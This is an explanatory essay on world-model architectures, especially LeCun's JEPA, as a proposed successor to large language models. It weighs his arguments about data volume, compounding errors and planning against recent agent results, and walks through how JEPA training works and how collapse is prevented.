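# World-model architectures as a proposed successor to language models

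## What world models are and what it would mean to succeed language models

A world model is a computer model, learned from data, that predicts how a situation will change, usually given some action. Some AI researchers expect systems built around world models to replace large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the main line of progress in AI. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who won the Turing Award, a top prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind much of today's computer vision. He quit as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

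The proposal predates the company and comes from LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper rather than a report of experiments. The paper sketches an agent made of six modules, the most complex of which is the world model. One module proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and another module scores those outcomes. LeCun did not claim to have originated the paper's ideas, almost all of which other people had already proposed in some form. He offered a way to combine them, and he expected that getting the whole system to work would probably take many years.

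### Language models and how they became agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "the cup fell off the", the network scores every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually followed would score slightly higher next time. To write, the program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session at Davos in January 2025, LeCun said a typical model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read.

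Text suits this method because the vocabulary is a finite list. LeCun observed in 2022 that a network can express its uncertainty about the next word by giving each word on the list a probability. Nobody can list everything a camera might show one second from now, and much of the argument for world models starts from that difference.

After this first stage the network can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and on problems with checkable solutions. On these problems the network writes out its reasoning, and the training reinforces reasoning that ends in a correct result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds particular improvement from the newer "reasoning systems" in mathematics, coding and science. heise online's *AI Safety Report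 2026*, an account of the same report, notes that developers increasingly look for gains in this later training. Much of what makes a current model useful therefore comes from training that the description "next-word predictor" leaves out.

Turning such a model into an agent took surprisingly little additional software. A program gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and has the model continue, repeating this until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "AI agents" for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides what an agent does into perception, planning, memory and execution.

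Nothing in this loop forces the model to work out what a command will do before issuing it. LeCun emphasizes this point in his slides for an April 2026 lecture, which the French Tech Journal (2026) posted. According to the slides, an LLM agent goes straight from a situation to an action and cannot imagine the effect, whereas a planning agent consults a world model first. This seems too strong as a description of current reasoning models, which often write down what they expect a command to do before they run it. It is harder to say whether expectations written in words can do the job of a world model, and the forecasts below partly depend on the answer.

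### A cup on a table

If someone gently pushes a table with a cup of coffee on it, the cup moves with the table, but a hard shove tips the cup over and spills the coffee on the floor. A person can predict both outcomes without having seen that table or cup before, because they know in general what happens to things that rest on other things.

A world model is a learned model that takes the present situation and an action someone might take, and predicts the situation that would result. LeCun gave nearly the same definition, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and added that such a model makes planning possible. For example, a robot that has to move a table with a cup of coffee on it can use the model to predict where the coffee would end up after a gentle push or a hard shove, then choose the push.

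The same definition has a compact mathematical form, which Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write as

$$T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Pi(\mathcal{S})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, and $\Pi(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of probability distributions over states. The model $T$ takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over next states, because the next state is rarely certain. For example, after the shove the cup might tip with probability 0.7 and slide with probability 0.3.

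No agent ever sees the full state. A camera shows the near side of the cup but not how full it is. A world model for use in the real world must therefore do both of the jobs LeCun lists, which are to estimate facts the senses do not supply and to predict what could plausibly happen next.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds run small-scale models of reality, and since the 1950s engineers have controlled machines by predicting the results of candidate actions. In the older systems, engineers typically wrote the model by hand, as equations. Researchers now want machines to learn the model themselves, mostly from observation.

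### Three things sold under one name

LeCun now calls "world model" a buzzword. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded" terms in AI in the startup's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The survey *World Models* (2026) found no accepted definition, and lists video generators, language models and medical simulators among the things called world models. Distinguishing three uses of the term is enough to discuss whether world models could succeed language models.

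**Video and 3D generators** produce a world for people to look at. Google's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it, and World Labs' Marble builds a 3D environment from a text prompt or a picture. Any world model that produces the future in full, as pixels, video or 3D scenes, is a generative world model. People judge generators mainly by how good the output looks, which can be misleading. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot over a city, where the buildings look flawless from the air but lose their structure when someone tries to drive between them.

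**Simulators** produce a world for other software to compute with. A robot can practise on a simulated table ten thousand times without breaking a cup, provided that the simulated cup has a definite position and weight and obeys the laws of physics. Hand-written physics engines have long done this job, and developers hope that learned models will do it more cheaply and for more kinds of scene. They have some way to go. Wang and colleagues went through 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 in which a program could ask the running model for the state of an object or for a physical quantity. (Some products straddle the line: Marble also outputs solid shapes that a physics engine can use.)

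**Predictors in an abstract representation** use an encoder to turn each input, such as a video frame, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input but need not preserve all of it. A predictor then computes the embedding of what comes next, so the system produces nothing a person can view. For the cup on the table, a good embedding would keep the cup's position and tilt but omit the reflections on its glaze.

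The purpose of predicting embeddings instead of pixels is to drop detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the exact position of every leaf on the roadside trees. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. When the hand lets go, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction, let alone the value of every pixel in the resulting video. A predictor of embeddings can leave out these unpredictable details, which a system that produces pixels would have to guess.

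LeCun's design for such a predictor is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns by predicting the embedding of a missing or future input instead of the input itself. The case for JEPA depends on the future being easier to predict in a learned representation than in the raw observations, which *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), co-written by LeCun, describes as a hypothesis. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees that pixel-perfect reconstruction should not be the goal but argues that reconstruction is still useful, because a blurred or missing object in the reconstructed picture shows what the compressed representation has lost. The laboratory's team thinks only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters, which seems right.

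Li sorts the field a little differently. Her third category is the planner, a system that outputs actions. A system that predicts embeddings does not choose actions by itself, but a planner can use its predictions to compare possible actions. Li also expects the categories to merge, because she thinks rendering a cup, simulating a push and planning a grasp all draw on the same knowledge of cups.

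Most work now called "world model" research is not on LeCun's proposal. Of the 163 papers that Wang and colleagues classified, 63 used diffusion, the standard technique of image and video generators, and 5 used a JEPA. Their survey undercounts research on JEPAs because it concentrates on generators and leaves out encoders that don't account for actions. Even so, an impressive new video generator is weak evidence that LeCun's architecture is about to replace language models.

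### What would count as a successor

A paradigm here is the basic design and training method that most of a field builds on at a given time. In the current one, a large network learns to predict the next token and then goes through further training. At Davos, LeCun said this paradigm had three to five years left, after which nobody sensible would use an LLM as the central component of an AI system. He was predicting that language models would lose their central role, not that they would vanish.

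A successor paradigm is one under which most frontier capability comes from systems whose core is not next-token prediction. Frontier capability means what the best AI systems of the day can do across all the work people want from them. The core is the part that works out what to do. If a household robot uses a language model to turn "clear the table" into a goal, and a JEPA then plans every movement, the robot's core is a world model and the language model is its interface. But if a language model runs a factory and calls on a physics predictor whenever it needs to know whether a stack of crates will hold, the core is still the language model.

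Under this definition, world models could take over robotics completely without succeeding language models, if language models still did the software, mathematics and office work. Succession is also separate from reaching human-level intelligence. A new paradigm could displace LLMs long before any system matched a human, and LLMs could conceivably reach that level first. LeCun told an audience at Brown University that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

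Some systems will remain hard to classify. In 37 of the papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, the model generates the future piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it. This is very close to how language models work, with video in place of text. If a system of this kind became dominant, it would be hard to justify calling it a successor to language models.

### Three courses and how to tell them apart

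Forecasts about world models fall into three groups. In a **gradual climb**, world models improve over many years, through useful intermediate systems, before they surpass language models. In a **sudden overtaking**, they look marginal until shortly before they surpass language models at most tasks, and the change takes about two years or less. In **absorption**, language-model systems incorporate world modelling, and no separate successor replaces them.

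Three measurements could distinguish these courses. The first is how long systems with a world model at their core take to go from beating the best LLM system at one valuable task to beating it at most of them, where beating it means doing paid work better or more cheaply. The second is how many useful systems appear during that time. The third is whether today's leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still lead at the end.

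| | Gradual climb | Sudden overtaking | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first valuable task won to most tasks won | Many years | About two years or less | The second date never comes |
| Useful systems in between | Many | Few or none | Many, but as parts or abilities of language-model systems |
| Today's leading laboratories | Have time to switch, so may keep their lead | Lose their lead unless they have the new method too | Keep their lead |

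On the first measure, world models' first win at a valuable task will probably be in something like robot control, where language models were never strong. That would be little evidence that they can also win in law or programming, and the forecasts differ on how long it would take to get from robot control to those fields. "Most tasks" is also vague, since counting tasks and counting the money paid for them could give different dates, though this hardly matters for telling two years from fifteen.

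The third measure is the least decisive. Google already builds world models, so one of today's leaders could still be in front after a sudden overtaking. World models could also disappoint while language models keep improving without them, which would look much like absorption from the outside. To tell absorption from this outcome, an observer would have to look inside the winning systems and check whether anything in them predicts the consequences of actions.

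How world models succeed language models would affect how much warning society gets. A gradual transition would give regulators, safety testers and workers years of experience with weaker versions, and absorption would at least leave them dealing with familiar companies and a familiar kind of system. After a sudden transition, they might have only months to adapt rules and tests designed for language models to machines that work differently. Even for today's agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes governance practices as "still emerging".

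## The case that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun thinks language models lack abilities that every intelligent animal has, and that more text and computing power will not provide them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he named four: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models could do none of these, or only in a very primitive way. He still expected people to build a whole ecosystem of applications around them. Some of his arguments about the limits of language models have held up better than others.

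### The child and the internet

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of text a language model trains on with the amount of visual data a small child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun multiplies that time by the rate at which the optic nerve carries data. He has done this calculation with two different sets of figures.

| | March 2024 | Later talks |
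|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Seen by age four | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's lead | About 50 to 1 | Roughly none |

On the later figures, 10¹⁴ bytes would take 50 million seconds, or about 14,000 hours, to pass through the optic nerve. This is a little less than the child's waking life. The child's lead has almost disappeared, mainly because LeCun cut his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate by a factor of ten.

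By the later figures, a child still takes in about as much data before starting school as a language model does in training, so LeCun again concluded that most human knowledge comes from watching and handling the world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he also argued at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

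Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's later estimate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, the same amount of data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns next to nothing. Text is much denser, because people mostly write down what they think someone else doesn't know. Fridman put this objection to LeCun in 2024 and asked whether language might already hold enough knowledge to build a world model. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and think. Someone building something out of wood, for example, relies on mental models that have little to do with words.

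Some redundancy is useful, though, because a system that learns by prediction needs parts of its input to be predictable from others. Television static has no redundancy, so in the technical sense it carries the most information per byte, but it contains nothing to learn. The most useful data must lie somewhere between a blank wall, which is entirely redundant, and static, and a byte count cannot identify it. LeCun assumes this in his own design, since a JEPA is designed to ignore much of the detail included in his byte comparison.

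People blind from birth receive nothing useful through the optic nerve, yet they can become lawyers or mathematicians. This is a problem for the argument that a shortage of visual data keeps language models from human-level intelligence, because the same shortage should hold blind people back too. The natural reply is that a blind child still picks up cups, drops them, hears them break and walks into tables. This seems right, but it changes the argument from one about the quantity of data to one about acting on the world and perceiving the results.

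LeCun said in 2024 that intelligence needs grounding in "some reality", which could be simulated. By that standard, an agent that practises writing programs, runs them and sees what happens already has some grounding, though not in physical objects. People rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass, for example, and a system trained only on text may never learn it. Developers now train many language models on images as well, which LeCun dismissed in 2024 as "basically hacks" because the models of the time did not learn from video.

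### Errors that multiply

LeCun's other well-known argument is mathematical. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer off every path that could still lead to a correct result. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent probability *e* of 0.001 of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Training can reduce *e* but cannot make it zero, so LeCun concluded that the only solution was to stop generating answers one token at a time.

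Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people run. The argument assumes that each token is equally likely to be wrong, whatever came before it, and that errors can never be corrected. LeCun himself called the first assumption, independence, a strong one in the Fridman interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

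Tokens differ in how much depends on them. In the sentence "the answer is 42", the model is far more likely to get the number wrong than the word "is". Arbuzov (2025) estimates in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. This alone doesn't make long answers reliable. If 50 tokens in 1,000 are critical, each with a 2% chance of error, and the rest carry no risk, the average error rate is still 0.001 and the whole answer is still correct only 36% of the time. Long answers are more reliable in Arbuzov's model because the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which is plausible for an essay but less so for a long calculation.

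The assumption that errors are permanent is more clearly wrong. As a commenter argues in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Early chatbots were bad at this. Published text rarely shows a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, so a model trained only to imitate such text has few examples to learn from.

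Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. If they had kept up even 99% accuracy, they would have had a 50% chance of a perfect record after 69 turns, by the formula above. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

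The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model's earlier answers contained, the worse it did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (2025) found a similar pattern in repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, where the chance of a flawless output stays high up to a certain length and then drops sharply. The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which errors at different tokens influence one another.

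Models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes because of earlier ones, and they could complete far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. LeCun's formula therefore underestimated how quickly errors accumulate in models that answer at once, whose mistakes led to more mistakes, and overestimated it for the reasoning models that replaced them.

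Sinha and colleagues also turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising *p*, the chance of getting each step right, from 99% to 99.9% makes the task that a model has an even chance of completing ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement would hardly show on a chart of test scores.

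AI agents have been completing longer and longer software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that this length was doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of METR's latest update, by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

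The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra's 12-hour figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that reasonable alternative fits would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

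Even so, the gap between these results and LeCun's conclusion is too wide for measurement error to explain. Suppose a week-long task takes an agent a million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, the agent could finish it half the time only if it made a fatal error on no more than one token in 1.4 million. It is much more likely that agents make many errors and fix most of them. When METR's researchers read failed runs in 2025, they noticed that newer agents adapted to their mistakes, while older ones had repeated the same unsuccessful action.

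A weaker version of the argument may still hold, in which the risk of failure builds up over a task even though agents can recover from single errors. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. METR had measured that fraction as a sixth to a quarter. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on.

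Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot support that conclusion. Suppose an agent has a low, constant risk of failure on some tasks and a high, constant risk on others. On short tasks it sometimes succeeds at both kinds, but nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the low-risk kind. The pooled success curve therefore falls steeply and then flattens, as though the risk declined over time, even though it is constant within each task.

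Zhao's way around this is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk falls over time, two successes are harder than that, because the agent has to survive the dangerous opening twice. If the risk rises, they are easier. In an older release of METR's data, the five frontier models found two successes easier than a task of double the length, which suggests a rising risk. In a newer release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. (Zhao adds that the result could also arise because human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI.)

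Long tasks are still riskier than short ones, perhaps by more than Ord now thinks. But the length at which the risk becomes serious has grown from minutes to days, even though models still generate one token at a time. Replacing token prediction with a world model would not remove the problem, because a world model that looks many steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can also compound.

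### Planning and foresight

In 2024 LeCun compared a language model to a person absorbed in a task who answers a question without really thinking about it. He argued that people normally plan what they will say before they say it, and that much of this planning involves no language. Someone who imagines a water bottle rotated 90 degrees, for example, is not thinking in French or English. A language model, he argued, produces one token after another without planning the answer.

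This was a fair description of many chatbots at the time, but it fits poorly with models that write pages of reasoning, try an approach, abandon it and try another before they answer. LeCun has since narrowed the claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a "pure LLM" does no search. He accepts that some systems do reason by search, with a language model writing many candidate answers and a separate network picking the best, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs.

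The narrower claim is probably true, but it matters less because people now use the whole system, in which a next-token predictor still generates the candidates even if another network rates them. LeCun's more important point is that a planner should know what an action will do before taking it. How much this matters depends on where the agent works. A programming agent that cannot foresee whether a change will break the program can make the change, run the tests and undo it a few seconds later. In mathematics, the consequence of a step is the next line. A robot carrying coffee across a room needs to foresee whether a movement will tip the cup, because it cannot undo a spill.

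In 2025 METR noticed that language-model agents struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information they needed. In such environments, trying things out is a poor substitute for predicting what will happen, which may explain much of why agents do better at some tasks than others.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests something closer to foresight. It puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard test setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

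That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot learn how a new environment works and plan in it. Perhaps they do it without anything LeCun would accept as a world model, but then a world model is less necessary for planning than he thinks. The games are still much easier to model than a kitchen, because they consist of colored cells on a grid and nothing happens until the player moves.

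### Cats, cars and dishwashers

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed decades ago that computers could do things people find hard, such as playing chess, but struggled with things people find easy, such as picking up an object. LeCun thinks this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds. He said in 2024 that language models could pass the bar exam, but that no AI system could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a 10-year-old can. He also often points out that no robot has the physical competence of a cat.

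Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so AI can drive, at least on roads its developers have prepared for, but it cannot learn to drive from 20 hours of practice. A teenager's 20 hours of practice come after close to 100,000 waking hours of learning how objects move, how slippery wet ground is and what other people are likely to do. This fits LeCun's argument that a machine with a good general model of the world should need only a little practice to pick up a new skill.

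The paradox is weak as an argument against language models because it applies to every other approach too. No robot is as competent as a cat, whatever software it runs. Some of the reasons have little to do with the choice between tokens and embeddings. Hands are hard to build, robots break, and nobody has recordings of touch on the scale of the internet's text. Several companies are now building robot models on top of language models, and if they succeed, it will show that the paradox was a problem of data and hardware.

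LeCun expects language models to struggle partly because noisy, incomplete sensor data leaves much of the future unpredictable. His group at Meta spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn about the world by predicting video in full, using most of the methods then available, and he called the results "a complete failure". In 2026 he told Manyika that cutting video into patches and treating them like words, as many researchers have tried, doesn't work that well either.

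Video generators provide the best counterargument. Diffusion models can generate a plausible next frame without computing the probability of every possible frame, and they have become very good at it. But a plausible frame may not be a correct prediction. A generator can draw a beautiful table and still show a cup sliding across it the wrong way, and a robot needs the cup's motion to be predicted correctly.

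### After the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to settle it for over 160 years. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, have verified the proof, according to Zvi (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

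Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. LeCun disagreed, remarking that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). He could say this without contradicting his earlier views, because he has long accepted that language models handle sequences of symbols well. He had also told Manyika that proofs and programs are special because a computer can check them, so a system can learn from its own attempts.

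Checking also defeats the compounding-error argument in mathematics. According to *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the proof runs to 250,000 pages. No person or program could write that much without a mistake, but with a checker they can find the mistakes and fix them.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, stresses that Claude did not produce the proof alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have produced it without such guidance. This is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit, but it does little to support LeCun's 2024 statement that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". That statement is wrong about the systems of late 2026, since a system that could neither reason nor plan would have been no use to Alpöge.

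Language models have a more mixed record on work that no computer can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. Faisal likewise reports that no model met the standard on work that depends on judgment. LeCun's explanation, which he gave to Manyika, is that developers have to pay experts for examples when only people can grade the answers, and there will always be questions the examples don't cover. But no physical limit causes this weakness, and language models have recently overcome several others that looked just as hard to fix, so it would be unwise to assume it will last.

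The evidence so far has not refuted LeCun's claim about continuous, noisy, physical data. No language model has been shown to learn a new physical skill as quickly as a child, or to predict from a camera image what a shove will do to a cup it has never seen. How much this matters depends partly on the definition of human-level intelligence. Someone who includes everything a person can do will side with LeCun, but someone who counts only desk work may think the gap hardly matters.

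Language models' limited grasp of the physical world matters less to whether world models will replace them than LeCun suggests. To replace them, world models would also have to be better at law, programming and mathematics because of what they had learned about the physical world. LeCun's belief that intelligence needs grounding implies that they would be. But in 2026 a system with no physical experience helped to settle the most famous problem in mathematics, which is evidence against that belief.

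## How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

A language model learns to predict the token that actually came next, which training cannot change. A JEPA learns to predict an embedding produced by an encoder that is still learning. This allows the JEPA to leave out details it cannot predict. However, the encoder can also make every target trivially easy to predict, so training can reach a low error without producing a useful model. Much of the research on JEPAs is about how to prevent this.

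### One training step

Suppose that *x* is a video frame of a cup on a table, *a* is a gentle push, and *y* is the frame after the push. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns *x* into an embedding of perhaps 200 numbers.
2. The predictor takes this embedding and the push, and computes a guess at the embedding of *y*.
3. The encoder, or a copy of it, turns *y* itself into an embedding.
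4. The training program measures the squared distance between the guess and the actual embedding. It then adjusts the encoder and predictor slightly, so that the distance would be smaller next time.

In symbols, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x), a) - \mathrm{Enc}(y) \rVert^2$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, a prediction of (0.5, 1.0) for an actual embedding of (0.7, 0.9) would give a loss of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) uses this prediction loss to train a small world model for control.

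The same method works on still images, where the predictor needs a location instead of an action. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes I-JEPA, a system from Meta that hides four blocks of a picture, each covering 15% to 20% of it, and predicts their embeddings from what remains visible. To test the embeddings, the researchers used a linear probe, which means they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output. They used 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. A high score means that the embeddings separate one kind of object from another. The choice of what to hide made a large difference, with I-JEPA scoring 54.2% using its own scheme and between 15.5% and 20.2% using three simpler ones.

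### What predicting pixels costs

Under squared error, the best guess about an uncertain quantity is its average. If a pixel on rippling water is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best guess is grey (0.5), which leaves an average error of 0.25 that training cannot remove. A small frame of 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels, and if a tenth of them flicker like this, they add about 1,250 to the total error, while predicting a 100-pixel cup wrongly could add at most 100.

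The flicker therefore adds a lot of noise to the training signal. The network also uses capacity on details that it can predict but that hardly matter, such as the grain of the table. If the encoder drops the ripples, the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

The I-JEPA paper tested this by training one version to predict embeddings and another to predict pixels. The first scored 66.9% on the linear probe with 1% of the labels and the second 40.7%, even though the pixel version trained for longer. A pixel predictor designed for the purpose does much better. The masked autoencoder, a well-known system of that kind, reached 67.1% when researchers could adjust the whole network to the task, against 69.4% for an I-JEPA of the same size. It was better than I-JEPA at counting objects, scoring 90.5% to 86.7%. Pixel prediction apparently teaches a network much of the same information but leaves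 it in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. I-JEPA had a clearer advantage in computing, as its largest standard version needed less than a tenth of what the masked autoencoder did.

Modern video generators also weaken the argument against pixels. Most of them compress a clip into a much smaller array of numbers, generate in that compressed space, and convert the result to pixels only at the end. They still differ from a JEPA in how they learn to compress. A generator's compressor has to keep enough information for a decoder to rebuild the picture, including details such as ripples, whereas a JEPA's encoder can drop whatever makes prediction harder. This difference may matter, because compression alone doesn't seem to be enough. The I-JEPA paper notes that BEiT, which predicts missing parts of a picture in a compressed space built for reconstruction, did worse after fine-tuning than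 a system that predicts pixels.

Predicting embeddings still leaves uncertainty about things that matter. If a shove tips the cup with probability 0.7 and slides it with probability 0.3, the best guess under squared error is a weighted average of the two embeddings, which may correspond to a half-tipped cup that never occurs. *VJEPA* (2026) points out more generally that squared error implicitly assumes the possible futures have a simple distribution. It proposes having the model predict its uncertainty explicitly.

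### Collapse

Suppose the training data are four pictures of a cup 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimeters from the edge of a table, and the same push moves the cup a slightly different distance each time. One encoder outputs the cup's position, and its predictor adds 5 to predict its position after the push. Another encoder outputs 7 for every picture, and its predictor always outputs 7.

| Position before the push | Position after | Guess with the position encoder | Squared error | Squared error with the constant encoder |
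|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 33 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **2.5** | **0** |

The constant encoder has the lower prediction loss, but its output cannot be used to find the cup. Training can also move gradually towards a constant encoder. If the first encoder divided the position by ten and its predictor added 0.5, the loss would fall from 2.5 to 0.025 without the predictions improving.

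Collapse can also be partial. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish complete collapse, in which all embeddings are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, in which they vary in only a few directions. If all 200 numbers in an embedding were copies of the cup's position, that would be dimensional collapse. Systems that rebuild their input avoid complete collapse almost automatically, because they can't reconstruct four different pictures from the same number. A JEPA lacks this protection because it doesn't reconstruct pixels.

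### Contrastive pairs and slow copies

The oldest remedy is to push the embeddings of different inputs apart. In a batch of *n* inputs, let $\hat{z}_i$ be the predicted embedding for input *i* and $z_i$ the actual one. A common contrastive loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\hat{z}_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\hat{z}_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

The loss is small only if the prediction is much more similar to its own target than to the other targets in the batch. A constant encoder makes all the similarities equal, so with four inputs the loss is log 4, or about 1.39, and training can reduce it only by making the encoder distinguish the inputs. The temperature τ, which sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the wrong targets most similar to the prediction, needs tuning. A bigger drawback is that the method needs a great many pairs to work well. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021)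 explains that developers must therefore use very large batches or store a bank of old embeddings.

I-JEPA and many other systems use a second encoder instead, a slowly updated copy of the first, to produce the targets. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the main encoder and θ′ for those in the copy, the update after each training step, as *DT-JEPA* (2026) writes it, is

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

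With α at 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the main encoder with each update. The prediction error adjusts only the main encoder and the predictor, so the target is fixed at each update, much like the next token in a text.

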